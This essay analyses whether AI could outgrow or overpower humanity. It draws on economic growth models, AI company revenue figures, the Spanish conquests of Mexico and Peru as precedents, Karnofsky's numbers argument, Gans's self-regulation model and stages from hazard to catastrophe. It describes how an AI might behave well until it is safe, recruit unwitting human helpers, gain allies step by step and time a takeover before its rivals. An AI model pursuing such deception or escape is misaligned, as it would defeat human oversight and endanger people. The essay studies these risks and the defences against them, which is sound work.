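*Taking AGI Literally*, a draft by the economist Tom Cunningham, reaches a similar growth rate with a standard formula in which labour's share of income is two-thirds. If AGI doubles the labour force every year, output at first rises by 59 per cent a year (2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59). The extra output pays for more buildings and machines, and soon output doubles every year too. Cunningham considers the objection that businesses take decades to adopt new technology. Slow adoption would delay the acceleration but not prevent it. Even if businesses close only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and possible output each year, actual output more than doubles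 in five years, while possible output reaches 32 times its starting level.

The calculation assumes AGI can do every job, including physical ones, which would require robots as well as software. A shortage of robots would keep growth much lower, which may partly explain why many economists expect far less. Cunningham cites a survey in which experts expected very rapid AI progress to add only about 1.5 percentage points to growth.

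Current figures show no explosion in economic growth. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects world output to grow by 3.2 per cent in 2026 and 3.3 per cent in each of the next two years. The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. Even an extra 0.6 points would cut the time the world economy takes to double only from 22 years to about 19. Fewer than one person in ten uses AI intensively at work every day, and most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised their work around it.

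These figures are some evidence against the idea that today's AI is about to transform the economy. They are much weaker evidence about AGI, because the feedback from output to labour begins only when machines can do nearly all the work.

### One company against the world

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though he considers this unlikely. The company would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. He estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far too much for the company to buy.

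Instead, the company might acquire $1 trillion of capital and use it to make more. Nine doublings would turn this into $512 trillion. If the monopoly lasted only nine months after the company acquired the first $1 trillion, the capital would have to double every month. Davidson at first thought this unlikely, because he expected automated factories to double about once a year soon after AGI. He later found it more plausible if a software explosion came first and produced much better AI than the first AGI. With yearly doubling, the company would need about nine years even if the rest of the economy didn't grow, and its monopoly on AI would have to survive rivals, courts and governments throughout.

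A company can block sales that would help a competitor more easily than a country can, because its managers can refuse them, whereas a government has to restrain thousands of firms that want to sell.

Anthropic's revenue is still a tiny fraction of world output. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, or $30 trillion a quarter, so Anthropic's revenue was equal to about 0.06 per cent of that quarter's output. This figure overstates the company's own contribution, because much of the money goes to suppliers of chips and power.

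The table shows how long Anthropic's revenue would take, at various growth rates, to reach 1 per cent and then half of current world output. The last rate is OpenAI's quarterly growth, from Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026).

| Growth rate | Years to 1 per cent | Years to half |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year (Anthropic, year to the third quarter) | 1.1 | 2.7 |
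| 47% a quarter (Anthropic, third quarter) | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 18% a quarter (OpenAI, reported in August) | 4.3 | 10.2 |

Reaching 1 per cent would make Anthropic larger than most national economies, and it could happen within a few years. Reaching half looks harder, because Anthropic's growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts annualised revenue at $81 billion. The figure was just over $65 billion in mid-August, which suggests that growth has since slowed to about 30 per cent a quarter. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, the company has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply.

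Customers also have to earn the money they spend on AI. A company that sells only thinking cannot collect half of world output while other firms still grow food and build houses. To reach that share, it would have to take over much of that work itself, which is why Davidson's scenario depends on physical capital.

Revenue may still be a poor guide to what an AI can do. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, although the models had become more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a price war with Chinese companies. If competition pushes the price of a legal document from $1,000 to $5, the AI company earns $5 and the customer keeps most of the benefit. The same competition is evidence that the technology is spreading, so low revenue can mean the AI is capable but its owner is not far ahead of its competitors.

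Some capability brings in no revenue. OpenAI's model solved hundreds of mathematics problems that nobody had paid it to solve. A company that kept its best model for its own research would earn nothing from it directly, and outsiders who watched only the company's sales might not notice the model until the company began selling the results of that research.

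## Cortés and Pizarro: small forces inside larger societies

An AI might become dangerous with far less than half of world output. In the early sixteenth century, two Spanish expeditions of a few hundred men each brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, which together ruled more than ten million people. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as precedents for a takeover by an AI that is only modestly better than its opponents. Whether they are good precedents depends on how the Spaniards won, and historians now explain the victories very differently than the Spaniards did.

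### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 people. On the way there, Cortés fought the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had held out against the empire for decades, and they then joined him. According to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), they contributed tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a safe place to retreat to, and knowledge of the country and of how its armies fought.

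Cortés entered the capital and took the emperor hostage, but war broke out there while he was away fighting a Spanish force sent to arrest him. According to the American Historical Association's *Some Interpretive Ideas*, he lost two-thirds of his men when he fled the city on 30 June 1520. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala and recovered there.

Cortés returned to Tenochtitlán in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* puts the Spanish share of the attackers at under 1 per cent. Most of the other attackers were subjects of the Aztec empire. In late June the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and tens of thousands of allies went home. The allies returned in July, when hunger and smallpox had weakened the city,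 and it fell on 13 August.

Spanish technology did matter. The defenders had learned to cope with much of it, but the American Historical Association's *The Reconquest of Mexico* notes that they were not ready for the thirteen large boats Cortés built to attack across the lake.

### Peru, 1532–1537

An epidemic killed the Inca ruler, Huayna Capac, before Francisco Pizarro arrived. Two of Huayna Capac's sons then went to war over the succession, according to Macmillan's *The Fall of the Incas*. One son, Atahualpa, had just won when he met Pizarro at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* puts Pizarro's force at 168 men, who ambushed Atahualpa and took him prisoner. Some 80,000 Inca troops were camped nearby, and the Spaniards killed more than 7,000 people within a day, according to PBS's *Guns Germs & Steel*.

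In 1533, 300 to 500 Spaniards marched from Cajamarca to the Inca capital, Cusco, and lost only five or six men. Spanish eyewitnesses wrote almost entirely about themselves, but the historian Jeremy Mikecz (2026), in *Re-Visualizing History*, estimates that more than 10,000 Andeans, Central Americans and Africans probably went with them, some of them enslaved. One clue is that the Spaniards recorded at least 17 tonnes of gold and silver, which alone would have taken about a thousand porters to carry. An Inca heir travelled with the column, Inca nobles scouted ahead, and the Wanka people supplied food, porters and fighters. Mikecz compares this march with a second campaign three years later.

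In 1536 Manqo Inka, until then an ally of the Spaniards, besieged them in Cusco. His men barricaded and flooded the streets and dug holes in them, so the Spaniards had to dismount. Pizarro sent five expeditions from Lima to relieve the city. Inca armies destroyed four and chased the fifth back to the coast.

Some of this fighting took place on roads that the Spaniards had used easily in 1533, so the mountains don't explain the difference. Mikecz thinks the main change was that many former allies had switched sides, which deprived the Spaniards of food, porters and news of what lay ahead. The Incas had also had four years to learn how to fight horsemen, so the comparison isn't a perfect test. But the colony's survival also fits his explanation, because Manqo's brother Pawllu and the general Pascac used their own power to protect it.

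### What Kokotajlo infers

Kokotajlo adds a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. From the three cases Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it

- has a tiny fraction of the world's resources;
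- is better than its opponents in technology and cunning, but not by much;
- knows very little about the region beforehand;
- is divided by quarrels of its own.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons were enough. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that experience made the difference. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century and the Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never met such invaders. No AI has experience of conquest, but Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for it. This is the most speculative part of the comparison, although an AI could at least study every surviving account of past conquests.

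In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo argues that an AI could take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. He describes takeover as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. A force of 500 men that doubled with every victory would number 128,000 after eight. He also suggests that the fight could be between people rather than against robots. People with AI advisers might defeat other people, and then find that the advisers were in charge.

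### How good are the precedents?

Many historians reject the question of how so few Spaniards beat such large empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books and calls the question misleading, because the Spaniards belonged to large alliances whose members had their own reasons to fight. One of the historians, Matthew Restall, now thinks even the phrase "native allies" makes the Spaniards too central, since local leaders often started the alliances.

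The objection rules out any claim that 500 men defeated an empire alone. It is less of a problem for Kokotajlo, who says himself that allies were crucial. He needs only the weaker claim that a small party joined a war between larger ones and ended up dominant.

However, the Spaniards were not clearly dominant in 1521. According to Oxford University Press, two Indigenous city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were then best placed to take over regional power, and wars of conquest continued for another 26 years. The conquest was therefore slower than Kokotajlo's summary implies.

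Disease is a more difficult objection. When readers raised it, Kokotajlo added the proviso that such takeovers happen in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a discussion of the essay, he argued that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had begun his conquest, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. These are good reasons to think disease wasn't essential everywhere, but dropping the proviso altogether goes too far, because in Peru an epidemic set off the civil war that gave Pizarro many of his allies.

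The invaders also had an empire behind them. It gave Cortés little help at first, since his expedition was illegal and he had to defeat the men sent to arrest him, though he then added the survivors to his army. Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their first audiences with local rulers only because they claimed to represent a powerful state. In the longer run, Spain could keep sending settlers and officials. An AI would have no such homeland, and it could copy itself only onto chips that people make and power.

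Other expeditions failed. Kokotajlo guesses that between half a dozen and a dozen wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Dyck describes how Pedro de Alvarado set out to take the northern Inca empire in 1534, lost many people in the snow of the Andes and arrived to find that rival Spaniards had already founded Quito. A low success rate is only partly reassuring, because there may be many attempts. If each of twenty attempts had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). People would presumably learn from the failures, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed.

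### Total and usable capability

An economy's total capability is never available for a single purpose, because its members disagree and compete, and outsiders can hire or persuade them. The world spends only about 2.5 per cent of its output on armed forces, and governments maintain most of those forces against one another. It took the Second World War to raise the United States' military share to about 40 per cent of output in 1944.

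Let *T* be the total capability of everyone except the attacker. Suppose that a share *f* of it resists, a share *h* helps the attacker, and the rest stays out of the fight. An attacker with capability *A* of its own has the stronger side when

A + hT > fT, or equivalently A > (f − h)T.

| Share that resists | Share that helps the attacker | Capability the attacker needs, as a share of T |
|---|---|---|
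| 100% | 0% | more than 100% |
| 10% | 0% | more than 10% |
| 10% | 9% | more than 1% |
| 10% | 10% | any amount |

Most arguments that no AI could defeat the rest of the economy assume the case in the top row, but Cortés's situation was close to the one in the bottom row. The formula is crude because it assumes that capabilities can simply be added up. But it explains how one part of a society or economy can defeat the rest, because the other parts do not all fight together.

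Capability that comes from allies is also easy to lose. Cortés nearly lost the siege of Tenochtitlan when his allies went home in June 1521, and Pizarro lost four expeditions after his allies turned against him in 1536. An AI that depended on human helpers would run the same risk if they found out what it was doing. Unlike the Tlaxcaltecs, who knew whom they were fighting for, those helpers might think they were working for an ordinary company.

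### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks that AIs no more intelligent than people could defeat humanity. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he leaves aside why they would want to and asks only whether they could. The argument has four steps:

1. A company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely.
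2. Training takes so much more computing power than running that the same chips could then run several hundred million copies for a year.
3. The copies earn money, buy more chips and make the software more efficient, until there are billions of them.
4. If that many skilled workers coordinated against humanity, they could win.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine an equally large population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation through the internet. They would be a serious threat even without bodies on Earth. He answers the objection that people could switch off the servers by saying that the AIs would mostly behave well until they had somewhere safe to operate, perhaps with help from human allies.

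His figure in the second step is hundreds of times the roughly one million copies of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic might now be able to run. Better chips and software may well make his figure achievable, so it isn't the main difficulty.

The argument depends more on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no one can overpower the others. He answers that this balance of power won't help if the AIs have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together. That is true, but it assumes a lot. If rival companies' AIs have different goals, the distinction between total and usable capability applies to them too.

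Copies of one model have the same training, so they are much more likely than people to act together. Karnofsky's argument is therefore stronger if one model does most of the world's AI work than if many different models share it.

### AI on the defenders' side

The Aztecs had no steel or horses of their own, but people facing a dangerous AI would have other AIs to help them. They could use these to check the dangerous AI's work and to look for and fix weaknesses in their own systems. They would also start with almost all the factories, armies and power stations. If they had a copy of the dangerous AI to study, they could look for a single flaw to exploit, as the attackers of KataGo did.

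An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its own goals would lose out if a rival AI took control, so it might report the rival's suspicious behaviour or help to stop it.

A balance of power protects people only if they can tell who the greatest threat is. The Tlaxcaltecs followed balance-of-power theory when they joined the newly arrived Spanish against the strongest power in the region. Carballo explains that they misjudged the result because empires in central Mexico dominated and taxed other city-states but largely let them run themselves, whereas Spain meant to rule directly. Two governments that feared each other might both accept help from an AI for equally sensible reasons.

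Rivalry can also make AIs act sooner. The forum post *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that an AI that waits grows stronger, but another may strike first and take the most accessible resources. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of success now and would have an 80 per cent chance in a year, but gets nothing if a rival acts first. It does better to act now if it estimates the chance of a rival acting first to be above 62.5 per cent, because (1 − 0.625) × 0.8 = 0.3. Such early attempts would be dangerous in the short term, but 70 per cent of them would fail, and they would warn everyone else.

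People can cooperate well once they see a threat. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox. Japan's leaders knew that Britain had defeated China in 1842. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan adopted Western weapons and industry fast enough to avoid becoming a colony.

In both examples, the threat was easy to recognise and there were years in which to respond. Karnofsky expects some warning signs from AI too, but compares them to those before a revolution, when people can go from obedience to open revolt very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Institutions that wait for proof of hostile intent may therefore respond too late, and would do better to agree in advance on what evidence would make them act.

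### Would an AI build something stronger than itself?

The economist Joshua Gans gives a very different reason for hope, which is that an AI might be afraid of its own successors. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In his model, each person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1, and anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. Let f(s) be the resources that people of strength *s* hold, and c(s) the cost to the AI of reaching that strength. The AI ends up with everything if

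f(s) > c′(s) for every s,

which means that each small gain in strength brings in more than it costs. For example, suppose that a hundred people have one unit each. If it costs the AI half a unit to overpower each one, it gains every time and never stops. If it costs two units for each of the fifty strongest, the AI stops halfway.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would care about power instead of paperclips, so it would take everything, including whatever the paperclip AI had. The paperclip AI therefore faces the same problem with the specialist that people face with the paperclip AI, and it leaves the specialist switched off.

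The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the first assumption is doubtful. An AI might improve its own software in small steps, or build a successor that also wanted paperclips. By Gans's own definition, there is no control problem when the AI and its successor have the same interests. His argument therefore applies only until AIs learn to pass on their goals reliably. People could also build a power-seeking AI themselves, and Gans accepts that his argument can't rule out the destruction of humanity.

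The model also rules out coalitions, which gave Cortés and Pizarro most of their strength. If the model allowed coalitions, a weak AI could recruit people without building a stronger AI, and people could combine against an AI stronger than any one of them.

Even with these limits, Gans identifies a real obstacle to an intelligence explosion. An AI that cannot be sure of its successor's goals has a reason to slow down, and perhaps to help people work out how to control AI.

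### From capability to catastrophe

None of these arguments shows how likely a catastrophe is, because an AI that could win a conflict might never start one, and a serious conflict might not end in disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set out the stages that lead from a hazard to a permanent loss:

1. AI creates a hazard, through its own goals, human misuse, careless organisations or competition.
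2. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. People fail to preserve or rebuild what they need for recovery.
7. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses either its civilisation or its influence over the future.

Each step needs its own evidence. An outstanding score on a reasoning test, for example, does not show that an AI could complete the whole sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki give no overall probability and warn that some steps may happen together or in a different order.

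The later steps greatly affect how often a hazard leads to the last of the seven stages. If each of the six transitions between stages has a 50 per cent chance once the stage before it has happened, a hazard leads to the last stage 1.6 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the figure is 53 per cent. The 90 per cent assumption is less extreme than it looks, because an AI that had already defeated every attempt to stop it could probably obstruct recovery as well.

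Sienicki and Sienicki also compare the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They call the difference the capability–control gap, and accept that nobody can yet measure it. This is a better way to judge danger than comparing AI with the whole economy, because bakeries and shipping companies add to world output but do little to control an AI. It could escape without outproducing them.

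Causing great harm may take even less capability. Smallpox killed vast numbers of people in the Americas, though a virus can't pursue goals. An accident or misuse involving a fairly limited AI could likewise reach the third or fourth stage. Human extinction is much harder to cause, since people live in many different places and some would probably survive even an unprecedented disaster.

People could permanently lose influence to AI without a disaster. They might hand over more and more important decisions because AI handled them well, until they no longer had the skills or institutions to take those decisions back. The Tlaxcaltecs also gave up power gradually. They chose to ally with Cortés, kept some self-government under Spain for the rest of the sixteenth century, and helped the Spaniards conquer other peoples as far away as Central America.
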